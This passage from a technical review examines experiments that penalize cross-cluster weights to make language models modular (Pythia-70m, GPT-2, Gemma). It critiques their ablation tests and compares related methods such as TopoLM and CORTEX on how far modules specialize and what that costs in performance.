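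Neither the second nor the third version of the paper reports an ON or OFF test for this model, so it is still unknown whether the clusters divide up the frequencies. Accuracy in an ON test could mislead. A cluster that computed only one frequency would still rank the right answer first, by a tiny margin, so it could answer every question correctly, as a full copy of the network would. A more informative test would find the frequency that best explains each MLP neuron's activation and count how often each frequency occurs in each cluster. Nanda and colleagues found that most neurons in their ordinary network respond mainly to one frequency, so matching neurons to frequencies should be straightforward. If the clusters had divided the work, each frequency would occur mostly in one cluster, which would rarely happen with random groups of 32 neurons.

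### Separating pretrained language models

Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2 small, on part of a Wikipedia data set while penalizing cross-cluster weights in the matrices that lead into and out of the MLP blocks. The table gives their results for Pythia-70m with different numbers of clusters. The last column is calculated from C and gives the typical (root-mean-square) size of a cross-cluster weight as a percentage of the typical size of a within-cluster weight, assuming clusters of equal size.

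| Clusters | C by chance | C before fine-tuning | C after two epochs | Typical cross-cluster weight after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 | 13% |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 | 0.963 | 10% |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 | 0.955 | 10% |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 | 9% |

Before fine-tuning, C is close to chance except with two clusters, and in three of the five rows it is slightly below chance. Fine-tuning raises it above 0.94 in every row. C ends up lower with more clusters only because there are more cross-cluster weights. The last column shows that these weights individually shrink slightly more as the number of clusters rises, so the lower C doesn't mean that fine separations are harder to achieve.

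Without the language-modelling losses, these scores show only that the weights can separate, which a large enough penalty can achieve in any matrix. The Pythia scores also come from after the second epoch, whereas Golechha and colleagues stopped after one epoch to avoid overfitting when they prepared GPT-2 for further tests.

GPT-2 small is a more demanding case than Golechha and colleagues' image classifiers. Each of its 12 MLP blocks has an input matrix, which maps the 768 entries of the residual stream to 3,072 neurons, and an output matrix, which maps the neurons back to the residual stream. In one run, the researchers penalized all 12 input matrices at once. With four clusters, this penalty applies to about 21 million cross-cluster weights, or 17% of the model's parameters, compared with 1.1% in the CIFAR-10 network.

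They penalized one matrix at a time and measured its maximum clusterability, the highest C they could reach before performance suffered. It was higher for the input matrix than for the output matrix in every layer except the first. They don't explain the difference. The learned gains of layer normalization may contribute to it, because they let training change the C of an input matrix, but not of an output matrix, without changing the function the network computes.

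For the run with all 12 input matrices, Golechha and colleagues plot the combined C alongside the training loss. They attribute sudden jumps in the loss to small batches, since learning from one batch can hurt the model's performance on other data. The loss curve can't show how much the penalty hurt performance, because it covers only the training text, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia would lower that loss in an ordinary model as well. They did fine-tune an ordinary GPT-2 on the same data for the same number of epochs, which is the right comparison, but they don't report the two models' losses.

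### Two readings of the cluster counts

Golechha and colleagues looked for specialization in GPT-2 by running an ON test on individual predictions. They divided an MLP layer into four clusters, kept one active at a time, and checked whether the model still predicted the right answer. For each sample, they counted the clusters that passed this test and compared the clustered model with the ordinary one.

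In the third version of their paper, the figure's caption defines this count as the number of clusters that can predict the answer on their own, but an appendix defines it as the number that cannot.

| Clusters that suffice alone | Count according to the caption | Count according to the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

According to the main text, which agrees with the caption, the high bars at 1 and 2 for the clustered model are evidence that most samples have only one or two clusters that can handle them, which would fit a division of labour. According to the appendix, the high bar at 1 means that for many samples, three of the four clusters are each enough on their own.

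An example shows how these situations differ. Suppose the model has to continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The margin is the score of "Paris" minus the score of the best wrong word, so the prediction is right when the margin is positive. For simplicity, assume each cluster changes the margin by a fixed amount. With the whole MLP layer silenced, the margin is 3, because other layers already produce the answer. Clusters A and C each add 2, B adds nothing, and D subtracts 4, so the full model's margin is also 3.

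In the ON test, the margin is 5 with only A active, 3 with only B, 5 with only C and −1 with only D. A, B and C each suffice alone, so the count is 3 by the caption's definition and 1 by the appendix's. But none of them is necessary, because the prediction stays the same when the whole layer is silent. It also stays the same in every OFF test, where silencing A, B, C or D leaves a margin of 1, 3, 1 or 7, respectively. Cluster B passes the ON test even though it contributes nothing to the margin.

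Now suppose the margin is −1 with the layer silenced and only cluster A contributes, adding 3. A is the only cluster that suffices on its own, and silencing it makes the prediction wrong. A is therefore a specialist for this sample, which counts as 1 by the caption's definition and 3 by the appendix's. Depending on which definition the code used, a high bar at 1 could consist of samples like this one or of samples that hardly need the layer.

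The appendix's definition seems more likely to match the code because it sets out the calculation step by step. It is also consistent with another figure's caption, according to which about 30% of samples rely on all four modules in the ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the clustered model. On this reading, no single cluster suffices for 30% of the ordinary model's samples, and at least one suffices for nearly all of the clustered model's. Clustering would then have made the groups more redundant or made the model rely less on the layer. The OFF test shows a smaller difference between the models, of about 10%.

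But the same paper also reports that the clustered GPT-2 got 80% of samples wrong with one module active in layer 5, which doesn't fit the finding that at least one cluster suffices for 99% of samples. If that finding holds, single clusters must succeed at least about a quarter of the time on average, so they can fail at most about 75% of the time. The two figures can both be right only if they come from different layers or different samples. Golechha and colleagues conclude that single modules typically can't solve a sample in either kind of model. They also report finding no task specialization, although they write in one heading that GPT-2 specializes on specific samples "to some extent".

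Even if the caption is right, the pattern wouldn't show a division of labour. Suppose each of the four clusters succeeds on a random 30% of samples, independently of the others. Then exactly one cluster succeeds on 41% of samples and exactly two on 26%, so one or two clusters handle about two thirds of samples. All four succeed on less than 1%. This resembles the reported pattern, even though the samples each cluster handles have nothing in common.

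The most useful control would be to silence all four clusters at once. Any sample the model still predicts correctly doesn't need the layer and should be left out of the count. The remaining samples could then go through the same ON and OFF tests using random groups of neurons from the clustered model, each the same size as a cluster. If the clusters specialize, each cluster should also have a higher success rate on some recognizable kind of sample, such as dates or closing brackets, than it has overall.

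The two models may also be tested on different samples, because the appendix's procedure keeps only those that a model predicts correctly when all its clusters are active. If the clustered model is less accurate, its samples may include a larger proportion of easy ones, which would lower its 1% figure for reasons unrelated to specialization. Using only samples that both models predict correctly would prevent this.

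### Chemistry questions and the choice of subtasks

The test on Gemma-1B comes closer to measuring what the clusters specialize in. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned the model, with four clusters, on chemistry questions, then switched clusters on and off and compared the effects on different categories of question. The data set covers organic, inorganic and physical chemistry, with topics such as alkenes, oxidation states and reaction rates. They found hardly any specialization in either the clustered or the ordinary model, and the clustered one performed worse.

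They suggest that clusters specialize only when the relevant features are already concentrated in particular neurons, and that their measure may work at the wrong level of detail. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) supports this idea in ordinary language models, scoring 939,008 MLP neurons across Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B for how strongly each favours a single domain. No neuron scored above 0.60 when the domains were subjects, but between 0.65% and 1.14% of each model's neurons did when the domains were languages and code.

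Silencing neurons confirmed the difference between languages and subjects. Silencing the neurons for one language mainly harmed that language, even after subtracting the harm from silencing equally many random neurons. In Mistral-7B, silencing 2,293 neurons for Chinese (0.5% of the model's MLP neurons) raised the loss on Chinese by 6.09 nats. This multiplied perplexity by about 440, since perplexity is e raised to the loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. Silencing subject neurons had no comparable effect.

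Chemistry topics are closer to subjects than to languages, so they were probably an unfavourable test for Gemma. A clusterability loss would be more likely to produce specialized clusters on text in several languages, but the results would need to be compared with those from an ordinary model, because ordinary models already have language-specific neurons. The neurons for Spanish and Chinese were mostly in the final layers, so a test in the middle of a network could miss them.

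Ordinary models may also have separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the neurons that language models use for tasks from four cognitive domains, and finds more overlap between tasks from the same domain. Similar wording within a domain might explain this overlap, so the study measured how similar the prompts were according to several models of word and sentence meaning, including the input embeddings of Qwen2.5-32B, the language model in its main analysis. The effect of domain remained after controlling for each measure. A test of clustered models would need the same control, because a cluster that responds to chemical vocabulary could easily be mistaken for one used in chemical reasoning.

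### Related constraints on language models

No other group appears to have repeated these language-model experiments, but several have imposed related constraints. Their results give some idea of how much separation hurts performance and what makes modules specialize.

*TopoLM* (2024) adds a loss that rewards nearby neurons for having similar activations, in a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small. Its validation loss was 3.075, compared with 2.966 for the same model without the spatial loss, so its perplexity was about 12% higher. The two models differed only in the additional loss, which makes the comparison a good way to measure its effect on performance. The experiment also showed that, unless the method prevents it, the model can lower the spatial loss by passing the same spatial pattern from layer to layer. Weight penalties are affected by similar shortcuts. In *TopoNets*, Deb,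 Deb and Murty (2025) trained GPT-Neo-125M and NanoGPT with a different spatial loss and report no significant drop in performance. Neither method penalizes weights between clusters, so groups of neurons with similar activations can still be strongly connected to other groups.

*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) builds the separation into the architecture of a model with 29 million parameters. When its attention heads were fully independent, the validation loss was 8% higher. Allowing the heads to communicate through a small set of learned numbers reduced the increase to 2.5%. If the original loss were 3, these increases would raise perplexity by about 27% and 8%. Limited communication is attractive for interpretability because it leaves only a few connections between heads to inspect. A clusterability loss could similarly penalize all but a few cross-cluster connections. Even the 8% increase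 is small compared with the additional computation that weight-sparse transformers need.

The clearest evidence of specialization comes from a method that doesn't separate the weights. Meng, Tang and Wong (2026), in *CORTEX*, divide a language model's matrices into small groups of parameters, such as one attention head or a block of MLP neurons. Each group belongs partly to a shared module and partly to modules for particular domains, such as code or legal text. Training works as follows:

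1. For each group, compute the gradient separately for each domain's text.
2. If the domains' gradients point in similar directions, move the group towards the shared module. If one domain's gradient is large and unlike the others, move the group towards that domain's module.
3. Update the shared module on text from all domains and each specialized module mainly on text from its own.

To test the result, they use a form of OFF test, removing one module's share of the weights and measuring how much the loss rises on each domain. They compare the learned modules with those of a model that uses the same training rule but keeps random assignments throughout. The small model was trained on six artificial tasks, such as copying and looking up symbols, and the two Qwen3 models were trained on six kinds of real text.

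| Model | Assignments | Loss increase on the module's own domain | Average increase on other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M parameters | Random | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 160M parameters | Learned | 0.190 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-8B | Random | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3-8B | Learned | 0.156 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3-32B | Random | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-32B | Learned | 0.166 | 0.006 |

The learned modules clearly specialize. In the Qwen3 models, however, removing a randomly assigned module also hurts its own domain at least three times as much as the others, probably because the training rule updates each module mainly on that domain. Without this control, the whole effect would seem to come from the learned assignments. The models with random assignments also have a higher loss even before anything is removed, so Meng and colleagues ran a further test in which they shuffled the assignments and removed weights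 of the same total size. The learned assignments were still more selective in the two models tested, the 160M model and Qwen3-8B.

On average, the specialized models had lower perplexity than ordinary models trained on the same mixture of text. But the method needs a domain label for every training example, whereas Golechha and colleagues hoped specialization would emerge without labels. It also leaves the connections between modules in place, so researchers can't study one module without considering what it receives from the others.

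A shared module may also help with clusterability losses. When Meng and colleagues left it out of the 160M model, the loss rose from 0.073 to 0.122, and the remaining modules became less selective on all six tasks. Language tasks share features such as vocabulary and grammar. Four equal clusters without a shared part have to duplicate these common functions or depend on other layers for them. A clusterability loss could instead leave one block of neurons free to connect to all the clusters, and penalize only the connections between the clusters.
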